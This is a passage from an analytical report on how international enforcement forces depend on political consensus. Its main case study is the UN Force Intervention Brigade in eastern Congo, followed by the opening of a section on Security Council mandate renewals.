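# Whether International Enforcement Forces Can Outlast the Political Agreement Behind Them

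## What an international enforcement force is and what holds it up

An international enforcement force is an armed unit that several states send, under an international mandate, to impose a decision on people who have not accepted it, such as a demand that a militia disarm or an invading army go home. Unlike most soldiers who serve abroad under an international flag, it has offensive authority, which means it may start operations against a named or described opponent as well as respond to attacks. The best-known example under UN command is the Force Intervention Brigade, which the Security Council created in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2013.

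An international enforcement force begins with an agreement among governments, and that agreement often breaks down before the force finishes its job. Ministers change, alliances shift, the host government finds other soldiers it prefers, or a major funder stops paying. By then the troops are already in the country, and whether they can still do what they were sent to do matters first to the people who live near their bases. It also matters to anyone who wants an international body to enforce rules on the most capable AI systems, because that body would also begin with an agreement.

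### Who may authorise force

The UN Charter, the 1945 treaty that founded the UN, forbids states to use force against one another, with two exceptions. A state may defend itself against an armed attack, alone or with allies, and the Security Council may authorise force. The Council has five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) and ten others elected by the General Assembly for two-year terms.

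Under Chapter VI of the Charter, which covers the peaceful settlement of disputes, the Council can investigate, recommend terms and urge the parties to negotiate or go to court, but it cannot coerce anyone. To use coercion, it must act under Chapter VII and first determine that a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression exists (Article 39). It may then impose measures short of force, such as sanctions (Article 41), and if it judges these inadequate, it may take military action (Article 42). Chapter VII decisions bind every UN member, and the Council does not need the agreement of the state concerned. A resolution that permits force usually contains the phrase "all necessary means" or "all necessary measures".

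Such a resolution needs nine votes, and any of the five permanent members can veto it by voting against it, even if the other fourteen members support it. An abstention is not a veto, so a permanent member that dislikes a force can let the resolution pass without endorsing it. China and Russia did this in November 2025, when the Council authorised a temporary International Stabilization Force for Gaza.

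*The 81st United Nations UNGA and future of UN Peacekeeping* (2026), an opinion article in the Mail & Guardian, argues that the threat of a veto is often enough to stop a mission before it reaches a vote. It points out that the Security Council last authorised a new peacekeeping mission in 2014, for the Central African Republic. The Council did authorise a small police mission in Haiti in 2017, but that replaced an operation already there. The General Assembly, where every member state has a vote, cannot authorise enforcement in the Council's place. It created a peacekeeping force for Suez in 1956, but with Egypt's consent and without any power to compel. Regional organisations such as the African Union also need the Council's authorisation before they take enforcement action.

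### Peacekeeping, enforcement, and who gives the orders

The word "peacekeeping" does not appear in the UN Charter. The UN developed the practice from 1948 onwards and has since deployed 71 operations, according to the General Assembly's president at an August 2026 meeting (UN transcript, *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing by the Secretary-General*). Morocco spoke at the same meeting for the Non-Aligned Movement, whose mostly developing member states supply the great majority of peacekeepers. It restated the principles that govern peacekeeping: the parties consent, the force is impartial, and soldiers use force only in self-defence or in defence of the mandate.

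The last phrase is broad. If the Council has told a mission to protect civilians, its soldiers may shoot to stop a massacre even if nobody has fired at them. Many peacekeeping missions now hold Chapter VII powers for this purpose but still depend on the host government's consent. A mission can therefore use force under Chapter VII without being an enforcement force. The better tests are whether it may go after an opponent on its own initiative and whether it may act without the agreement of the parties to the conflict. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, used the second test at the August meeting when he said that enforcement action does not necessarily require the conflict parties' "strategic consent". The Brigade falls between peacekeeping and enforcement because the Council gave it offensive authority but placed it inside a peacekeeping mission that Congo's government had agreed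 to host.

In a UN-commanded force, the Secretary-General appoints the force commander, who reports through the head of the mission to UN headquarters in New York, and UN members share the cost. When the Council only authorises a force, it gives legal permission, and the participating states supply the generals, the soldiers and usually the money. The US-led coalition that drove Iraq out of Kuwait in 1991 worked this way, as do the new force in Gaza and the Gang Suppression Force in Haiti, for which the Council set up a UN support office in September 2025. Security Council Report, an independent organisation that follows the Council's work, noted in its *March 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) that the Council's decisions on Gaza and Haiti had started a discussion about a move away from UN-run missions. Such a move would change what a force depends on, because an operation ends if a lead state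 that provides the command, most of the troops and much of the funding leaves, whereas a UN-commanded force relies on many more governments.

### The four supports

| Support | Who controls it | How they withdraw it |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate: the legal decision that sets tasks, powers, size and end date | The Security Council, with nine votes and no veto | By letting it expire, narrowing the tasks, or agreeing on wording too vague to act on |
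| Host-state consent | The government on whose territory the force operates | By asking the force to leave, or by refusing flights, equipment and access |
| Troops | The troop contributors, meaning the states that lend soldiers or police | By recalling them, or by adding national caveats: limits, declared or not, on how commanders may use them |
| Money | For UN-commanded forces, the General Assembly, which sets the budget and each member's share, and then the national governments that pay | By cutting the budget, or by paying late or not at all |

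A force authorised under Chapter VII of the UN Charter does not legally need the host government's consent. Few have tried to do without it for long, because soldiers need ports, roads and airspace, which a hostile host government controls.

The UN owns none of the four. The Charter's drafters intended the Council to have national troops on call under Article 43, but no state has ever signed the necessary agreement. According to a United Nations meeting summary, Jean-Pierre Lacroix, the head of UN peacekeeping, told the Council in September 2025 that more than 60,000 peacekeepers from 115 states were serving in 11 missions. Each of those states can withdraw its own personnel.

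Everything in the table depends on political consensus, meaning enough agreement among the states that authorise, host, staff and fund a force for it to act. That agreement can fall well short of unanimity. In 2025 the Security Council renewed the mandates of eight peacekeeping missions, and by Security Council Report's count four of those votes were not unanimous. All eight missions kept their legal basis. The votes are a weaker guide to whether the missions could still do their work, because a government that abstains in New York may also control soldiers or money, or have influence over the host.

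### How a quarrel in New York reaches a patrol

Suppose two permanent members disagree about a rebel group. One sees it as a neighbour's proxy and wants it broken up by force, while the other sees a local grievance that calls for talks. Neither wants to use its veto, so diplomats settle on wording both can accept, such as "appropriate measures". Guterres described this general pattern to the Assembly in August, saying that member states differ even over how to understand a threat, and that this leads to unclear mandates and missions without united backing.

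Planners must then turn that sentence into orders. An officer who interprets it boldly risks casualties in an operation that part of the Council will later disown, so officers tend to interpret it cautiously. Defence ministries in the contributing countries have followed the same vote, and one of them calls the colonel leading its contingent and tells him to keep his troops off the northern road.

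The host government can also see that the Council is divided and unlikely to punish it for obstruction. It can weaken the mission without expelling anyone, for example by holding surveillance drones at customs. In *The United Kingdom stands ready to work with the UN*, a statement to the Council, Britain's deputy ambassador Kate Foster (2026) complained that some host states restrict essential equipment, which leaves missions less aware of what is happening around them and less able to respond. Missions also lose equipment, such as helicopters, when member states withhold their payments.

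This chain ends with a lieutenant who has two vehicles. She has no drone to look over the next ridge and no aircraft to evacuate a wounded soldier, and her instructions from home are to return before dark. She drives the main road in daylight, writes her report and goes back to base. The mandate is still in force and authorises her to attack the group camped eight kilometres beyond where she turned round.

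### Three levels of durability

An enforcement force can "survive" in three senses. It may still exist in law, with a valid mandate. It may still operate, which means that it patrols, searches, arrests or attacks as its mandate allows. And it may still achieve its purpose, such as disarming a militia or keeping a border quiet. A force can keep its legal mandate for years after it has stopped operating and achieving its purpose.

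Suppose a hypothetical force of 4,000 soldiers has authority to disarm militias in a border province, and the Council extends its mandate by a year every December. In the fifth year the host government closes the province's airfield. The two contributors with combat troops forbid those troops to operate at night, then forbid them to operate more than ten kilometres from base. In the eighth year the force still has a commander, a budget and a flag, and it files a report every day, but it has not disarmed anyone for three years and the militias collect tolls within sight of its gate.

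Real institutions get into the same condition. Security Council Report's *August 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) reports that the Council's sanctions committees, the groups of diplomats who oversee sanctions, functioned only at a minimal level in the first half of the year because members could not agree on how to share out the posts. The case involves no soldiers, but it shows how a dispute over appointments can idle a body whose legal basis is intact.

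How long a force lasts is a poor measure of its success. A force that has closed may have finished its work. According to the Mail & Guardian article, two-thirds of UN peacekeeping operations since the Cold War were completed successfully and withdrew. The article also describes what Cedric de Coning, a scholar of peace operations, calls the stabilisation dilemma. He argues that where no political process exists, a mission that protects people well reduces the pressure on ruling elites to settle the conflict. On his account, a mission can operate competently for many years while making its own goal harder to reach.

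### Two expectations about what happens when agreement ends

One view is that an enforcement force lasts only as long as the coalition behind it. States contribute soldiers and money for their own reasons and withdraw them when those reasons no longer apply. Realist scholars of international relations, such as John Mearsheimer, take a similar view of international institutions in general. They argue that powerful states shape institutions to suit their interests, and that institutions have little force apart from those interests. The UN mission in Mali fits this view. The country's military government told the mission to leave in 2023, and the Security Council ended its mandate that year.

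The opposite expectation is that institutions persist through inertia. Staff have contracts, budgets roll over, and somebody has to propose and defend ending a mission. Robert Keohane argued in *After Hegemony* (1984) that states find it easier to maintain an existing arrangement than to build a new one, so cooperation can outlive the balance of power that produced it. UN military observers have watched the ceasefire line in Kashmir since 1949. India has maintained since 1972 that their mandate has lapsed, but they remain because the UN holds that only the Security Council can end the mission. But these observers are few and unarmed and cost other states very little, and inertia may be much weaker when staying means combat.

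The two accounts make different predictions. If a force depends on its coalition, it should shrink or stop soon after an important supporter defects, whatever its mandate allows. If inertia sustains it, renewals should pass despite abstentions and complaints, and closure should take years even when hardly anyone defends the mission. Both accounts could be right, with inertia preserving the mandate and the coalition deciding whether troops carry it out. The useful evidence is what a force did in the months after it lost a source of support, because a single vote or withdrawal cannot distinguish between the accounts.

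### The Secretary-General's 2026 review

The UN recently gave its own account of the problem. In September 2024 the member states asked Guterres to review all forms of UN peace operations, and he submitted the review to the General Assembly and the Security Council on 20 August 2026 (A/80/798-S/2026/600). According to United Nations Peace Operations' *Review on the future of all forms of UN peace operations* (2026), the two departments that run peacekeeping and political missions led the work and consulted member states, regional partners and civil society. The review contains 15 priorities and 47 recommendations, according to the Institute for Security Studies' *UN peace operations review may struggle to deliver for Africa*.

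Guterres told the Assembly that geopolitical polarisation has eroded agreement about when to deploy missions, what they should do and what counts as success. He said no peace operation can succeed without "solid and cohesive support from Member States". According to the Emirati news agency WAM (2026), the written report makes the same diagnosis and also describes a persistent mismatch between tasks and resources and a funding crisis that sent thousands of peacekeepers home from autumn 2025. In September he told the Council that in nearly ten years he had seen what peacekeepers can do with its backing and "what they endure when it is divided", as Anews reported.

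The idea is not new. In 2015 a high-level panel made the "primacy of politics" one of its four main recommendations. In 2023 UN document S/2023/646 described the limits of ambitious mandates that lack adequate political support. The International Peace Institute's *Ten Years after HIPPO* (2025) judged that the panel's recommendation on politics had gained the most rhetorical support of the four. Repeating the claim does not prove it, and the officials who manage the missions have an interest in blaming the members. Still, Guterres's position is close to the first expectation, and he has seen more of these forces from the inside than most critics of that position have.

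Guterres takes a narrower view of force than the Council's past practice reflects. He said peacekeepers should deploy only where there is a peace agreement or at least a robust ceasefire. He also told the Council that most missions now work where peace remains elusive, so applying his rule strictly would exclude many places where UN troops already are. According to the Institute for Security Studies, the review treats peace enforcement and counter-terrorism as "beyond the scope" of UN peacekeepers. Guterres allowed that enforcement by regional organisations or coalitions of willing states "might be justified" in some circumstances, if the Council authorised it and it respected humanitarian law and formed part of a political strategy. UN missions could then support these forces.

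The institute objects that this leaves open who would do the fighting. The African Union is an obvious candidate, and a 2023 Council resolution allows UN members' assessed contributions, which they are legally bound to pay, to cover up to 75 per cent of the budget of an African Union-led operation. The first attempt to use that rule, in Somalia, failed in 2025 because the United States opposed it. To deal with unreliable hosts, the review proposes formal agreements between the Council, the UN Secretariat and the host government, but the institute doubts this remedy because it thinks the agreements would favour the host. Guterres leaves office on 31 December 2026, and his successor has no obligation to adopt any of the review's proposals. The review does not bind the Council either, which in 2013 gave a brigade of UN peacekeepers in eastern Congo the task that Guterres now wants others to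 perform.

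## The Force Intervention Brigade in Congo, 2013 to 2026

On 20 November 2012 the March 23 Movement (M23), a rebel group, took Goma, a city of around a million people on Congo's border with Rwanda. The UN had 1,500 peacekeepers there and the Congolese army had 7,000 soldiers, according to *The UN Intervention Brigade in the Democratic Republic of the Congo*, a 2013 International Peace Institute brief by Fiona Blyth and Patrick Cammaert, a retired general who had commanded UN troops in eastern Congo. The army fled and the peacekeepers let the rebels in. Former rebels, many of them Congolese Tutsi, had formed M23 that April when they mutinied against the army, which they had joined under a peace deal of 23 March 2009. UN investigators reported that Rwanda armed the group and gave it orders. Rwanda denied this.

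The peacekeepers belonged to MONUSCO, the UN stabilisation mission in Congo, which had about 20,000 troops. Chapter VII already authorised them to use force to protect civilians, and Cammaert and Blyth point out that their rules of engagement allowed offensive operations for that purpose. UN troops had used similar powers to pursue militias in the north-eastern district of Ituri between 2005 and 2007, but by 2012 few troop-contributing countries wanted to do so again. Some commanders, often on orders from their own capitals, treated the mandate as setting the maximum force they could use, while others treated it as setting the minimum. A few weeks after Goma fell to rebels, a mission spokesman explained that peacekeepers did not fight armed groups "unless they're threatening the population", and the mission apparently did not consider the occupation of a city such a threat.

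MONUSCO therefore had most of the legal power it needed. It lacked soldiers whose governments had agreed in advance that they would attack.

### From a regional plan to Resolution 2098

Congo's neighbours had been planning such a force since July 2012. They agreed on a "Neutral Intervention Force" of about 3,500 soldiers through the International Conference on the Great Lakes Region, a group of governments in and around central Africa. Uganda pushed for it and South Africa supported it. The plan would have cost around $100 million, and the group had never run a deployment of that size. After Goma fell, the UN adopted the idea. According to the International Peace Institute, this allowed the UN to regain the initiative and avoid having a second foreign force operating next to its own.

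M23 left Goma after eleven days, under pressure from neighbouring governments. On 24 February 2013 eleven African states, including Rwanda, signed the Peace, Security and Cooperation Framework in Addis Ababa. Congo promised to reform its army and institutions, and its neighbours promised to stop supporting armed groups. Rwanda held an elected seat on the Security Council that year, and on 28 March it joined a unanimous vote for Resolution 2098, which created the brigade. The brigade's first opponent would be M23, which UN investigators accused Rwanda of running.

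The Council placed this "Intervention Brigade" inside MONUSCO for one year, under the mission's force commander. The Brigade could "carry out targeted offensive operations", alone or with the Congolese army, to stop armed groups from expanding, "neutralize" them and disarm them. The Council did not define "neutralize", which could cover anything from arranging a surrender to killing. The Brigade was to leave once a Congolese rapid reaction force could take over.

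In the resolution, the Council also stated that it was establishing the Brigade "on an exceptional basis and without creating a precedent". This clause was meant to reassure several states, including some that supplied troops to MONUSCO, that feared UN peacekeeping would turn into counterinsurgency. It let a government vote for this brigade and still oppose the next one. The Council has kept the clause in every renewal, and the Brigade has now existed for thirteen years.

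South Africa, Tanzania and Malawi each supplied an infantry battalion of 850 soldiers. An artillery company, a special forces company and a reconnaissance company brought the total to 3,069. James Mwakibolwa, a Tanzanian general, led the Brigade, and the UN called the Brazilian general Carlos Alberto dos Santos Cruz out of retirement to command MONUSCO's whole force. The Brigade relied on the mission's helicopters for air support. M23, which had more than 1,300 fighters, wrote two letters threatening a "massacre" if the contributors sent their troops. The troops began to arrive in May.

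All four supports were then in place. The Council was unanimous, Congo's government wanted the Brigade, the countries contributing troops had volunteered to fight, and the UN's peacekeeping budget covered costs the region could not afford.

### The defeat of M23

M23 was already weaker by then. Early in 2013 two of its leaders, Bosco Ntaganda and Sultani Makenga, had fought each other for control. Ntaganda lost, fled to Rwanda with several hundred of his men, and surrendered at the US embassy in Kigali in March. The Congolese army had also improved. The government recalled some of the officers who had lost Goma, appointed new commanders and sent better-trained commando battalions to the front.

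The Brigade's first major battle came in late August, in the hills around Kibati, from which M23 could shell Goma. Congolese infantry carried out most of the assaults, while UN artillery and attack helicopters struck rebel positions and Brigade soldiers fought alongside the army. A shell killed a Tanzanian officer. After about a week, M23 gave up the hills.

Peace talks in Kampala then stalled. On 25 October the army attacked again with the Brigade's support and took M23's main towns within a week. The last fighters held a few hilltops near the border until army artillery and UN helicopters fired on them in early November. M23 announced the end of its rebellion on 5 November, and Makenga crossed into Uganda with most of his remaining men.

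Challenges Forum (2014), a network that studies peace operations, wrote of the Brigade's "success in defeating the M23 militarily". Stearns (2015), in *Can Force be Useful in the Absence of a Political Strategy*, argued that the defeat owed as much to diplomatic pressure on Rwanda as to the Brigade. From mid-2012 the United States, Britain, Germany and other donors suspended or delayed aid to Rwanda, whose government depended on foreign money for a large part of its budget. According to Stearns, this was the first time since 2002 that Western donors had openly identified Rwanda as a spoiler and put serious financial pressure on it. When the final offensive began, the Rwandan army "pulled the plug" on M23, which fled with relatively little fighting.

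The two battles of 2013 suggest different explanations for M23's defeats. In August the rebels lost the heights even though UN investigators were still reporting Rwandan support for them, so the army and the Brigade have a good claim to that result. In October M23 collapsed within days. Rwanda's decision to stop helping may not explain all of the speed, because the Brigade had still been deploying in August and was stronger by October. But the rebels fled with little fighting once that help ended, which suggests that losing it affected them more than the extra UN troops did.

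Even the diplomatic pressure on Rwanda is hard to separate from the Brigade, which included South African and Tanzanian troops. Stearns notes that continued support for M23 would have meant a proxy war with these two regional rivals, which raised the stakes for Rwanda's government. A brigade from outside the region, such as one from Uruguay, would not have had that effect. At most, the evidence shows that the Brigade helped to secure Goma and shortened the war. There is little reason to think it could have won against a committed Rwanda, which it faced twelve years later.

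For the moment the Brigade had survived at all three levels of durability: it had a valid mandate, it was attacking, and M23, the group it had come to fight, had left Congo. But it had not disarmed M23's core fighters, who were in camps in Uganda and Rwanda while the Congolese government and the rebels argued over amnesties and the terms of the fighters' return.

### The FDLR and the two generals

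The Brigade's next planned target was the Democratic Forces for the Liberation of Rwanda (FDLR), a Rwandan Hutu group whose founders included participants in the 1994 genocide. Rwanda has long cited the FDLR's presence in eastern Congo to justify its own interventions there, so an attack on the group would have removed Rwanda's grievance along with the militia.

Tanzania and South Africa, two of the three governments behind the Brigade, did not want that attack. Stearns reports that they were less willing to send their troops against Rwanda's enemies than against its allies, and that Tanzania's government called the FDLR "freedom fighters" and said Rwanda should negotiate with them. In July 2014 regional governments gave the FDLR six months to disarm, but only a small part of the group did.

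The deadline passed on 2 January 2015, and MONUSCO and the army prepared a joint operation. The government then appointed two generals to lead its side, Bruno Mandevu and Sikabwe Fall, whom the UN had linked to serious human rights abuses. UN policy forbids support to security forces where there is a real risk of grave violations, so the mission asked the government to replace them. President Joseph Kabila refused, and in February his government renounced UN support and sent the army alone against the FDLR. Military cooperation did not formally resume until January 2016.

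The Brigade's unchanged mandate allowed it to attack the FDLR without Congolese soldiers or generals, but it did not do so. Contributing countries had become less willing to use their troops, and the Congolese government had become less willing to accept operations on the UN's terms. Which mattered more is unclear, because the dispute over the generals gave reluctant contributors a respectable reason to avoid a fight they had never wanted. The Brigade still existed in law and could operate elsewhere, but it had stopped operating against the FDLR and so could not achieve its purpose there.

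This happened less than two years after the Council created the Brigade, when the troops were still relatively fresh and no great power had turned against the mission. The FDLR had perhaps 2,000 fighters and no foreign army supporting it.

### Semuliki

The Brigade later did much of its work around Beni, in the north of North Kivu province. There it fought the Allied Democratic Forces (ADF), an armed group of Ugandan Islamist origin that had begun a long series of massacres in 2014. On 7 December 2017 attackers overran much of a small Tanzanian base at Semuliki, on a road through the forest. In hours of fighting, they killed 15 Tanzanian peacekeepers and wounded more than 40. It was the worst attack on UN peacekeepers since 1993.

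The UN sent Dmitry Titov, a former senior peacekeeping official, to investigate. His team concluded that all the circumstances pointed to the ADF, and it also found serious faults in the mission. MONUSCO had no workable plan to reinforce or extract the soldiers at the base. The team identified gaps in training, including in the Brigade, problems of command and leadership, and shortages of aviation, engineers and intelligence. Cammaert and Blyth had warned in 2013 that bad roads would make the Brigade dependent on helicopters that the rest of the mission also needed.

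Semuliki suggests that the Brigade's troubles did not come entirely from politics in New York. Tanzania had kept its soldiers in a dangerous place, and some of them died there. The weakness was in troops and money, specifically training, aircraft and planning, though this was partly political too. In March 2017 the Council had cut MONUSCO's troop ceiling by 3,600 while the United States pressed for savings. The attack damaged the Brigade's operations because it is hard to start an offensive from a base that cannot count on rescue.

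The Brigade continued to attack for a time. In November 2018 it joined the army in an assault on an ADF stronghold near Beni, in which six Malawian peacekeepers and one Tanzanian died. The ADF survived and the massacres continued. In November 2019 crowds in Beni burned UN buildings, angry that peacekeepers with helicopters and armoured vehicles could not stop attackers armed with machetes. In late 2021 Kinshasa turned to the Ugandan army, inviting it to fight the ADF inside Congo.

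That operation, called Shujaa, is still running. In *Resolution 2808 (2025)*, the UN Security Council calls on Congo and Uganda to give MONUSCO full access to the areas where Ugandan troops are active. MONUSCO has offensive authority against armed groups, but it needs the Ugandan army's permission to enter these areas.

### The protests of 2022 and the plan to leave

M23 returned in November 2021. In June 2022 it captured Bunagana, a town on the Ugandan border, and Bintou Keita, then head of MONUSCO, told the Council that the group was behaving more and more like a conventional army. She warned that the mission might face a threat beyond its capabilities if the attacks continued. The Brigade had built its reputation by beating M23, and people in Goma wanted to know why it did not simply do so again.

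In mid-July the president of Congo's Senate told a crowd in Goma that the mission should pack its bags. Ten days later protesters stormed UN compounds there, and the violence spread to other towns and killed more than 30 people, including UN personnel. On 31 July Brigade soldiers returning from leave opened fire at the Kasindi border post, apparently without provocation, and killed at least two people. The shooting strengthened the protesters' case that the mission should leave. The UN promised to hold the soldiers to account.

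Host-state consent was now failing. The Brigade still had its legal authority, but hostile crowds made ordinary patrols risky, and a government facing elections had strong reason to side with the crowds. In September 2023, President Félix Tshisekedi asked the General Assembly to speed up the mission's departure. In November, his government and MONUSCO agreed that the mission would withdraw province by province, beginning with South Kivu, where it ended operations in June 2024. *MONUSCO's rigid mandate hinders civilian protection in eastern DRC*, an analysis in Premium Times, gives December 2025 as the target date for the withdrawal.

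The next steps never happened. As M23 advanced in North Kivu, the government lost its enthusiasm for an early exit, and the plan stalled in the second half of 2024. Congo and the UN formally paused it in a joint letter on 12 May 2025. By then M23 controlled the capitals of both Kivu provinces.

The withdrawal plan is the clearest case of the Brigade nearly losing its legal mandate. The Congolese government, which had welcomed the force in 2013, set a date for its end, and the Security Council agreed to withdrawal in principle. The mandate survived because the Brigade had failed to stop its enemy's advance.

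### Goma falls again

On 27 January 2025 M23 entered Goma for the second time, with far more help than in 2012. UN experts estimated in 2024 that 3,000 to 4,000 Rwandan soldiers were operating with it in North Kivu. UN troops fired artillery and used attack helicopters around Sake, on the western approach to Goma, and fought alongside the Congolese army and a southern African regional force. The fighting killed at least three MONUSCO peacekeepers, two South Africans and a Uruguayan.

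The mission's job included helping the Congolese army hold Goma, but that day peacekeepers inside the city took up positions to defend their own base. MONUSCO's *Sergent Matias Reyes décoré de la Médaille Mbaye Diagne* (2026) describes how a Uruguayan paratrooper helped wounded Congolese soldiers reach safety as they streamed towards the UN base without their weapons. The UN gave him its medal for exceptional courage in June 2026.

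M23 took Bukavu, the capital of South Kivu, in February. Some Congolese blamed the departure of MONUSCO, which had left the province eight months earlier. The fall of Goma, another provincial capital, suggests that the peacekeepers' presence would have made little difference to who held Bukavu. M23 had captured Goma about three weeks earlier, despite thousands of UN troops in and around the city.

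The Brigade had now failed completely in its purpose, or at least the part for which it was famous. Its ability to operate failed more slowly. M23 closed Goma's airport and restricted peacekeepers' movements in the territory it held, so troops with authority to attack an armed group were living under that group's administration. Of the four supports, the mandate and the money remained, though the money was about to shrink. Consent had been unreliable for more than two years. Willing troops were scarce, and even with more of them the force would have been too small to fight Rwandan regulars.

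### Resolution 2808 and the Brigade in 2026

M23 took a third city, Uvira, on 10 December 2025, six days after the presidents of Congo and Rwanda signed a peace agreement in Washington. Modern Ghana's *UN Security Council votes to extend DR Congo mission by one year* reports that capturing Uvira gave M23 control of the land border with Burundi and cut Congo's army off from help from that side. M23 announced a withdrawal a few days later under American pressure. On 19 December, the Security Council voted to extend MONUSCO by one year.

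In Resolution 2808, the UN Security Council extended the mission and the Brigade to 20 December 2026. The Brigade's powers are nearly the same as in 2013. It may still "carry out targeted offensive operations" to neutralise armed groups, alone or with Congolese forces, and the resolution repeats the earlier disclaimer that this sets no precedent. The Council kept the ceiling of 11,500 troops for the whole mission. It also condemned M23 by name, demanded that Rwandan forces leave Congo, and asked contributing countries to place as few caveats as possible on the use of their soldiers.

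The Security Council renewed MONUSCO's mandate unanimously, but only after contentious negotiations. Security Council Report's *Vote on MONUSCO Mandate Renewal* (2025) describes three rounds of talks, after which China and Russia objected to the draft three times. They had wanted to extend the old mandate unchanged and ask the Secretary-General for a report. They also resisted making ceasefire monitoring a priority task because they did not want MONUSCO to appear subordinate to the peace processes that the United States and Qatar were running.

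The United States proposed exempting M23 from the Brigade's offensive operations for as long as the group took part in peace talks in good faith and kept its commitments. Other Council members found that hard to accept just after the capture of Uvira, and the final text contains no exemption. Formally, the Brigade may still attack M23. But the Council also authorised MONUSCO to help monitor a ceasefire between M23 and the government, and because this work depends on M23's cooperation, a commander could not easily do it while attacking the group.

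The mission's actual troop strength was already well below the ceiling. It had 9,177 troops in October 2025, according to allAfrica's *UN Vows Orderly Peacekeeping Transition As South Africa Withdraws Troops*. By December it had sent 755 troops home in a first round of reductions, with more to follow under a contingency plan (Security Council Report, 2025).

On 12 January 2026, President Cyril Ramaphosa told Guterres that South Africa would withdraw its more than 700 soldiers. According to allAfrica's *South Africa Withdraws Troop Contribution to MONUSCO* (2026), the South African Presidency described the decision as unilateral and said it needed to "consolidate and realign" the armed forces' resources after 27 years of peacekeeping in Congo. The Presidency said the withdrawal would be complete before the end of 2026. It did not mention the defeat at Goma, although the timing suggests the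 two may be connected.

Without South Africa, only Tanzania and Malawi remain of the three original contributors, as Security Council Report listed them in March. The Brigade loses a third of its original infantry and one of the two countries whose involvement once worried Rwanda. Soldiers from outside the region, including a Kenyan quick reaction unit, have also served in the Brigade in recent years.

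The rest of MONUSCO has moved towards monitoring. In February 2026 the mission's interim head flew to Goma to prepare its ceasefire work, on the first UN helicopter to land at the city's airport since Goma fell. Bénin Web TV's *le Conseil de sécurité de l'ONU doit statuer en décembre* (2026) reported that by September the mission was providing logistics for a first field visit to verify the ceasefire. James Swan, who now leads MONUSCO, met Congo's defence minister on 15 September and stressed that the verification body's operations, logistics and equipment needed strengthening, according to allAfrica's *La MONUSCO réaffirme son appui au mécanisme de suivi et de vérification* (2026). Peacekeepers also remain in Goma. MONUSCO's *À Goma, un nouveau bataillon des casques bleus uruguayens* (2026) reports that a Uruguayan contingent of 748 changed command there on 1 September.

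The Council has tried to protect the mission's remaining freedom of movement. In June it extended its sanctions to cover armed groups that seriously obstruct MONUSCO by denying access or blocking patrols, as France's representative noted in the United Nations' *Unanimously Adopting Resolution 2825 (2026), Security Council Extends Sanctions Regime* (2026). The measure penalizes a practice that had carried no penalty, though a travel ban may matter little to a commander who already runs two provinces.

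As of early October 2026, the Council had not decided what happens after 20 December. It can renew the mandate, change its priorities or restart the withdrawal, according to allAfrica's *L'Onu réfléchit à des missions de paix plus ciblées* (2026). Congo will take part in the decision because it holds an elected seat on the Council for 2026 and 2027.

### Why the Brigade declined

Guterres's explanation, that missions fail when their members are divided, fits the Brigade's early years best. By 2015 it had beaten M23 and still had its mandate, its funding and most of its equipment. It did not go on to fight the FDLR because its contributors were unwilling and the Congolese government had quarrelled with the UN. Political support also collapsed in Kinshasa in 2022 and 2023, and in Pretoria by 2026. The explanation fits the Security Council less well, because the Council voted unanimously both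 to create the Brigade in 2013 and to renew it in 2025, despite a great deal of failure in between.

The UN's own Semuliki inquiry supports poor equipment and command as an explanation for the force's failures. These problems explain why 15 soldiers died without rescue and why a force designed to be mobile spent so much time in fixed bases, but they explain much less about the second fall of Goma. In 2013, attack helicopters had given the UN and the army a large advantage over lightly armed rebels. By 2025, as the Security Council recorded in Resolution 2808, Rwandan forces had brought surface-to-air missiles and suicide drones into eastern Congo, and there was GPS jamming in M23's territory. Two more helicopters would have been vulnerable to the same missiles.

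The best single explanation for what happened in January 2025 is that M23 had become a much stronger enemy. The Council designed a brigade of 3,069 to fight a rebel force less than half its size. By December 2025 the United States was accusing Rwanda of fighting beside M23 with 5,000 to 7,000 troops. But neither the FDLR nor the ADF had comparable support, and the Brigade still failed against both.

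M23's strength also depended partly on politics. Rwanda chose to send those troops, and the donors who had penalized it for such a choice in 2012 acted more slowly the second time. In November 2024, two months before Goma fell, the European Union approved another €20 million for Rwanda's military deployment in Mozambique. The United States had sanctioned a Rwandan brigadier general in August 2023, but stronger sanctions on the government minister James Kabarebe and top army commanders came only after M23 had taken Goma. The most important consensus in 2013 was on putting pressure on Rwanda, and the Security Council could not renew that consensus by passing a resolution on the Brigade.

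Critics of the mandate have a harder case to make, because the brigade won in 2013 and lost in 2025 under nearly the same wording. Premium Times calls the mandate too rigid and too limited in territory, since MONUSCO must stay inside Congo while the armed groups cross borders, and its growing list of tasks spreads its resources thinly. The article recommends more flexible rules, better intelligence sharing and more support for local forces. The first two might help, but supporting local forces has been a problem from the start.

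UN experts have documented that the Congolese army, the Brigade's natural partner, has supported the FDLR, one of the groups that the Brigade is meant to neutralise. In Resolution 2808, the Council demands that this support stop, but also authorises joint operations with the same army. In 2013 the Rift Valley Institute's *The perils of peacekeeping without politics* warned that MONUSCO had inherited a reputation for siding with the government, and that peace operations cannot replace a political process. M23 has since made use of that reputation by accusing MONUSCO of having joined Kinshasa's military coalition. M23 also controls the roads that the mission's ceasefire monitors need to use.

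## The mandate: how votes renew, narrow or end a force

The Security Council kept renewing the Brigade's mandate for years after the Brigade stopped winning. In 1999, a single veto ended a UN mission in Macedonia, although the host government praised the mission and the Secretary-General wanted to keep it. Whether a mandate lasts depends in large part on what happens when Council members cannot agree on the next one.

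Few of the missions in this section are enforcement forces. Most patrolled or monitored, and one was unarmed. But the Security Council votes on every mission under the same rules, so an enforcement force faces the same risks.

### How a renewal is made

A UN peacekeeping mandate usually runs for a year, sometimes for six months. Before it ends, the Secretary-General reports on the mission and recommends what to do with it. One Security Council member, called the penholder, then drafts a resolution. France holds the pen for Lebanon, Britain for Somalia and the United States for South Sudan. Diplomats from all fifteen members negotiate the text. The penholder revises it and puts it "under silence", so it counts as agreed unless a member objects before a deadline. An objection "breaks silence" and reopens negotiations. Once the penholder thinks the text will pass, it puts the final draft "into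 blue", a term that comes from the blue ink used for final drafts, and the Council votes soon afterwards.

By then the members have usually settled the important questions, as the negotiations over the UN Interim Force in Lebanon (UNIFIL) showed in August 2025. The Council sent UNIFIL to southern Lebanon in 1978 to confirm an Israeli withdrawal. After the 2006 war between Israel and Hezbollah, the Iran-backed Lebanese armed movement, the Council also assigned it to monitor the ceasefire under Resolution 1701. The mandate was due to end on 31 August 2025. Lebanon asked for another year, and the Secretary-General recommended it. According to Security Council Report's *UN Interim Force in Lebanon (UNIFIL)* (2025), only the United States entered the talks wanting to close the mission.

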